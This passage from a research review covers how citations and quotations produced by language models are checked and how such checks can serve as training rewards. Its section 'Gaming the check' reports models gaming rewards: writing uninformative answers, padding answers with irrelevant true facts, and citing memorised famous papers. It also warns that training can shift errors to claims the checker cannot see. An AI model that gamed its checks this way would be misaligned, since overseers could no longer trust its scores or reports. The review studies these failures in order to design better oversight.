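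The missing evidence was usually in the guidelines. When a second model searched the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. Most of its unsupported claims therefore needed a longer or better-chosen quotation. Telling models that the quotation must support every point helped most of them, but their quotations still supported fewer claims than the guidelines did.

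Even a long, accurate quotation can mislead. The focus-group paper could have quoted the sentence about the range from 1 to 96, and a program would have confirmed every word. An ellipsis can omit a "not", and a quoted sentence may report a view that its source later rejects.

Al Kalbani and colleagues found that tools can quote an article accurately but misclassify how it uses a term. Three tools read the same 102 articles, recorded how each one used the term "Spanish plume" and supplied a supporting quotation. A script found every quotation from two of the tools, Codex and Claude Code, in the cited article. But Codex misclassified 79% of passing mentions as substantial discussions, and Claude Code misclassified 40%.

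The third tool, NotebookLM, altered the wording of seven of its 101 quotations. In a separate literature review, it attributed a sentence to a 2024 article that doesn't contain it. The sentence came from a referee's comment on the manuscript. A program that searched the web for the sentence would have found it and accepted the quotation, so the check has to search the cited article itself.

Quotation checks are still worth running because they take almost no compute, expose invented evidence, and let a person read one sentence instead of a whole paper.

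### Can a language model be the judge?

The case for model judges is that they agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other. On about 120 claims, the *HalluHard* judge agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the content, and the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The annotators needed around ten hours, so checking thousands of answers by hand would be impractical. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the judge's kappa with two human annotators was 0.86 and 0.81, compared with 0.85 between the humans. Reviewers in the medical studies had an average kappa of 0.73.

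A small model can serve as the judge. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to classify citations in five ways, and its agreement with the majority of three annotators ranged from a kappa of 0.79 to 0.88.

One argument against using language models as judges is that they tend to be too lenient, which makes the systems they assess look better than they are. In *InsightRAG*, the judge and a human agreed on 20 of 24 citations, and the judge was more lenient in all four disagreements. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) tested three judges, which agreed with people 80% to 95% of the time. In one sample, the weakest, Grok 4.1 Fast, missed 14 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged six supported ones.

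High agreement also doesn't make individual flags reliable. Suppose a judge is right 88% of the time on both sound and faulty quotations, and it checks 1,000 quotations from medical journals, 17% of which are faulty. It would correctly flag about 150 and wrongly flag about 100, so only 60% of its flags would be right. If only the 8% with serious errors counted as faulty, 39% of its flags would be right.

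Qian and colleagues found that acting on such verdicts automatically can make answers worse. Measured against two law-trained annotators, their judge detected poorly supported claims fairly well, with a precision of 80% and a detection rate of 88%, but it agreed with them only weakly on which of four verdicts to give. When the system had to rewrite each answer until the judge approved almost every claim, the share of answers with the right conclusion and traceable citations fell from 70.8% to 48.1%. The final version of the system records the judge's verdicts for the reader but doesn't use them to decide whether to accept an answer.

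A model judge's verdicts also need checking, because the judge may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the answer, especially if both are the same model. Unlike string comparison, a model judge can be influenced by text planted in the source, so *CompareDR* instructs the judge to ignore any commands it finds there.

Model judges are good enough for comparing systems and choosing which claims people should check first, if someone has measured their errors on similar material. They aren't reliable enough to justify accusing an author. Walters and colleagues sensibly allowed the model only to pass citations, and required it to support each pass with an exact passage from the page. A person made or confirmed every adverse judgment. This protects against false accusations, but people should also check a sample of the passed citations, because model judges tend to accept citations they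 should reject.

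## Using registry checks to train and oversee models

A developer can run a registry check during training as well as on finished text, so that the model learns to produce fewer bad references. The usual method is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes several answers to the same question, a program gives each one a score (the *reward*), and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

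When a registry check is the training reward, a program extracts the references from each answer, looks them up and scores the answer. Nobody has to label the answers by hand, so the program can score many thousands of them. But the model learns whatever raises the score, so the scoring details matter a great deal.

### When a model should cite

Suppose the reward is 1 for a sound reference, 0 for admitting that there is no source, and −λ for a bad reference, where λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. If the model has a probability p of getting the reference right, citing earns this much on average:

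```
p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ)  =  p − λ(1 − p)

above 0 when  p > λ / (1 + λ)
```

If a correct citation scores 1, a wrong one scores −λ and "no source found" scores 0, the model should cite only when its confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "no source found".

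Most tests of language models have no penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know", and they argue that this scoring rewards guessing. Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, because a guess still scores better than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing convincing. They derive the same penalty rule by starting with the confidence t that an answer should require, then setting the penalty at t/(1 − t). (The preprint gives the penalty for a 75% target as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

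The rule assumes that the model can judge its own chances, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave four models from 2025 a set of 4,326 factual questions and stated the penalty in each prompt. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose. Knowing the penalty also helped, raising GPT-5's average score at a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below the zero they would have earned by always replying "I don't know".

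The wording of an answer also does little to show whether it is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for answers without one, and this difference is too small to base a threshold on.

Models abstain more often when the prompt allows it. Naboulsi asked 12 open models the same questions under different instructions. When the models were told that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%.

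### What a flawed checker rewards

The calculation so far assumes that the checker is always right. Suppose instead that it sometimes flags real papers. With λ = 3, citing a real paper that the checker flags half the time earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1 on average, so the model does better to say nothing, even if it is certain that the paper exists. If the checker flags the paper only 2% of the time, citing it earns 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−3) = 0.92 on average.

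In general, the model gains by citing whenever the chance of a flag is below 1/(1 + λ), or 25% when λ is 3. If the checker also catches 95% of bad references, the confidence a model needs depends on how well the registry covers the kind of paper in question:

| Sound papers of this kind that the checker flags | Average reward for citing one | Confidence needed before citing |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.92 | 75.3% |
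| 5% | 0.80 | 77.8% |
| 20% | 0.20 | 93.3% |
| 50% | −1.00 | Never worth citing |

Differences of this size occur in practice. The checkers in Kim and colleagues' benchmark flagged 44% of valid references to one machine-learning conference and 9% of those to a computer-vision conference. With λ = 3, a valid reference would earn −0.76 on average for the first conference and 0.64 for the second. A model trained on that reward would learn to cite computer-vision papers more often simply because their references had DOIs. The reward would also discourage citing regional journals, books and work in languages other than English.

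Raising the penalty makes this worse. At λ = 9, a false-alarm rate above 10% makes the average reward for citing a sound paper lower than the reward for abstaining. Lowering the penalty makes inventing references more rewarding, because an invented reference receives an average reward of 1 − d(1 + λ), where d is the checker's detection rate. At λ = 3, a checker that catches a quarter of inventions gives them an average reward of zero, the same as abstaining. If it catches fewer, the model gets more reward on average for inventing a reference than for abstaining.

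One option is to score both "not found" and "not checked" as 0, and to apply the penalty only when a record contradicts the reference. This does much less harm to authors in poorly indexed fields, though the model still earns more by citing papers that the registry lists. But an invented reference that resembles no real paper now receives no penalty. Such references will appear in answers if another part of the reward favours answers that look well sourced, which is plausible. Naboulsi trained a scoring model only on surface features of citations, never on whether the works existed. It gave higher scores to the output of models with further training 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more.

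The choice of training questions can also favour well-indexed work. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ATTRICITE*, trained a small model to find the missing citation in a published passage. They kept a passage only if a Semantic Scholar search based on its text returned the right paper. This filter is sensible because the model can't learn from a question it has no way to answer, but it means the model never trains on works that are hard to find.

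### What training has achieved

The experiment by Choi and colleagues comes closest to using a bibliographic registry as the reward. The model, Qwen3-4B, could take up to five actions, such as searching Semantic Scholar or reading more about a result, and had to choose one of the papers it had found. It received a reward of 1 if its choice matched the record of the paper cited in the original passage, and 0 otherwise. After training on only 350 passages, its accuracy on 299 newer passages rose from 49.4% to 59.8%.

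Without this training, Gemma 4 31B, a model about eight times as large, got 72.0%, so training with the reward did not make up for using a weaker model. The measured accuracy may understate how useful the choices were, because another paper could support a passage equally well and still get no credit.

A model that has to choose from search results can't invent a paper. Kalai and colleagues note that references have been a prominent source of hallucinations, even though people mention most publications often enough, in CVs, announcements and other papers, that a model should learn them well. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. If so, training is better spent on teaching a model when and how to look things up than on teaching it to remember references.

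Other experiments reward correct facts rather than correct references. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used the reward derived above with λ = 1. They compared it with a reward that treated "I don't know" as an error. These are the average results for Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of questions, with retrieved documents to consult:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
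| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| 1 if correct, −1 otherwise | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| 1 if correct, 0 for no answer, −1 if wrong | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Giving abstention a neutral score removed more than half of the wrong answers, but it also lowered the share of correct answers by about eight points compared with the reward that forced a guess. The trade-off was less favourable for a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, working without documents. Its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, and its correct answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%.

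Whether this is careful enough depends on how much harm an error does. When the trained Llama model answered, it was right about 70% of the time. That is well above the 50% that λ = 1 requires, but for a user who considers a wrong answer three times as bad as a right one is good, the model would still do worse than if it never answered.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) extended this to long answers. They collected up to ten web pages for each training question, and a second language model compared the whole answer with the most relevant passages. The answer earned 1 if it contradicted none of them and 0 otherwise. A claim that the pages didn't mention therefore passed, whereas it would fail with a checker that treats a missing record as evidence of fabrication. They discarded questions with fewer than three pages, so this training also favoured well-documented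 subjects.

For the larger model, Qwen3-8B, the share of wrong claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the claims it stopped making were mostly wrong. The model's average score on tests of reasoning, coding and following instructions stayed about the same.

The results for short questions were less reassuring. On one set about little-known subjects, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, so most of its answers were still wrong.

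### Gaming the check

A model can also raise its score in unintended ways. The reward in *Train for Truth* gives "I don't know" the same score as a correct answer, so a model could get full marks by never answering. A second term prevents this by penalising the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made that term too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers.

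It is harder to prevent a model from citing or stating true things that are irrelevant to the question. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that Wildes is an immigration attorney, said that details were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The scoring program checked each claim against web searches and gave the answer a high score.

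They then trained Llama-3.1-8B with several rewards. One part was the share of claims that web searches supported, another the number of supported claims, and a third a language model's verdict on whether the answer was better than the original model's. A different language model, GPT-4o, compared the final answers with the original model's:

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Answers GPT-4o preferred to the original |
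|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Share supported | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share and number supported | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share supported and better answer | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The second reward produced the worst answers, even though it had the best factual scores (the first two columns). Adding the comparison with the original answer lowered accuracy by a few points but made the answers useful again. Even with that comparison, giving the number of claims ten times as much weight brought the preference rate back down to 45.7%.

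A registry check is probably easier to game in this way than a check of claims. A model needs to memorize the bibliographic details of only a few dozen famous papers to give every answer a flawless reference list. Each reference would pass the existence check and the field check, even if it didn't support the sentence it was attached to.

*HERALD* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examined a related gap in a reward for models that search before they answer. The reward reliably marked down nonexistent sources, but it sometimes accepted a real source that the model had never retrieved. A stronger penalty for citing anything outside the search results closed the gap in all the paper's tests. In training, citation precision rose by only about two points over the three test sets, and the penalty applied in so few attempts that the model had little chance to learn from it. The check takes little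 compute, since a program only has to compare the references with its own log of the search.

*DR Tulu* (2025) combines such a check with a judgement of whether the cited text supports the claims. The first part of its citation reward is the share of cited identifiers that exist in the store of retrieved text. An answer with a single, valid citation would get full marks on this part. A language model therefore also rates how well the cited text supports each claim and decides whether any uncited claim needed a citation. Without the check on uncited claims, the model being trained could avoid every penalty by leaving out its references.

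*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) deals with irrelevant facts by splitting a difficult question into linked statements. The model has to name the people or things involved, cite pages that support each statement, and connect the statements to the final answer. A true fact about immigration law would get no credit unless it was part of that chain. Both designs rely on a language model's judgement, so they are subject to its errors.

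Models don't always game the reward. *ReFIne* (2025) rewarded models for referring back to earlier sections of their own reasoning, which they could have done with empty phrases, but Claude Opus judged that 91.8% to 98.0% of the references used the cited section's content. This was easier than citing the literature, though, because the cited text was already in the model's context.

### How much of an answer a registry can check

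Suppose a model's report contains 100 factual claims, of which 10 are false. A registry can check 40 of the claims, including 6 of the false ones. If the checker catches 90% of those and someone corrects every error it finds, this is what remains:

| | Claims | False before the check | False after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | 40 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Not checkable | 60 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 4.6 |

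The check removes more than half of the errors with only a few database queries. Improving detection would help little, because even a perfect checker would leave 4 errors. Making other kinds of claim checkable would help more. If registries could check half of the claims they currently can't, and those claims contained half of the 4 errors, the same 90% detection rate would leave 2.8 errors.

The figure of 40 in 100 is invented, and the closest measurements are of citations, not claims. Naboulsi checked 40,840 language-model citations against scholarly and legal databases. The lookups classed 21.7% as real and 42.9% as fabricated, and could not settle the other 35.4%. Even the settled verdicts were unreliable, and agreement with human labels across all lookups in a hand-checked sample was only 46%, which is far too low to use the lookups as a reward.

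Those citations were unusually difficult. A third of the questions were designed to have no correct source, another third required little-cited work, and one of the databases was unavailable. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues matched 95.1% of the references in published papers at the first attempt. The share was much lower for statistics. When Google tried to check figures against Data Commons, it found no answer to about three quarters of its questions.

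All these shares leave out claims that have no citation or figure to look up. The parser in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* recognised a citation only if it had at least two signs, such as an author and year or the name of a journal. "Researchers have shown that" has none, so a claim introduced that way is never checked against a registry. Models often cite nothing in everyday answers, so 40 checkable claims in 100 may well be too optimistic there.

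### Does this scale to the supervision of AI?

The first advantage of registry checks is that they need little computing power. A laptop can compare a reference with a local copy of a registry. Checking claims by web search and language model takes much more. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, checking the claims in one answer this way originally took about two minutes. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to under five seconds, but they needed 32 high-end processors just for the checking.

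The evidence is also easy to inspect. A person who knows no chemistry can see that a reference and a record list different authors, and anyone who saved the record can repeat the comparison later. Most importantly, the person doesn't have to trust the model, because a publisher or a court created the record for its own purposes. A persuasive answer can't make up for a missing record, but it could mislead a second model acting as judge.

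However, training on the check may move errors to claims that the check doesn't cover. In the example of 100 claims, training might eliminate all six false claims from the checkable group but lead the model to make three of them without a reference. The checker would then find no errors, but the report would contain seven false claims, compared with 4.6 when someone only ran the checker and corrected what it found.

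The biographies in *Train for Truth* suggest that training can remove errors without shifting them to other claims. Wrong claims fell from about 21 to 5 per biography, with no matching increase elsewhere in the text. However, that reward covered the whole answer, so errors could only have shifted to claims that the web pages didn't cover. A registry reward covers only part of an answer, and the experiments above don't show what happens to the rest. A developer can find out by having people check a random sample of the claims that the registry check doesn't cover, before and after training. If the error rate rises, the registry score is misleading.

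A second objection is that readers will take a passed check for proof that the claim is true. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), 197 participants saw answers with citations, and 83 (42.1%) opened at least one. Participants who checked more citations trusted the answers less. Those who checked random citations trusted the answers no more than answers without citations. So people who open a citation can apparently tell when it is irrelevant, but most people don't open any. Checking may not have caused the lower trust, since distrustful people may check more.

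The experiment had no citations marked "verified", so it can't show whether such a mark makes people check less. Some of the 42% would probably have stopped checking, since the work would appear to be done already. If the mark meant only that the source exists, this would be a loss, because those readers might have noticed that the source was about something else. A label such as "paper found, content not checked" is more accurate and gives readers a reason to open the paper. Researchers could test the label by showing people the same faulty answers with different marks and counting how many errors they notice.

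Registries also lag behind new knowledge. Most of the checkers in Kim and colleagues' benchmark flagged all 35 genuine preprints from early 2026, so a reward with λ = 3 would have scored each one at −3. A model trained that way would learn to cite older work. Marking recent items "not checked" avoids the penalty but leaves the newest claims unverified.

Registries cannot confirm results that no human expert has yet examined, which seriously limits their use in overseeing models that do research, because supervisors most need help with those results. A record appears only after somebody publishes the result, and even then it shows only that the paper exists. Registry checks can still cover the earlier papers, datasets and software packages that the work relies on, which gives experts more time to examine the new part.

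Finally, a check measures accuracy less reliably once a developer has trained a model on it. The model may have learned the quirks of one registry or matching program, in which case its score on that check will overstate its accuracy. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They used different models for training and evaluation but the same general method, and no human checked the results. For references, a developer can easily take a better precaution by training with one registry and matcher and reserving another registry, with separately collected records, for testing.
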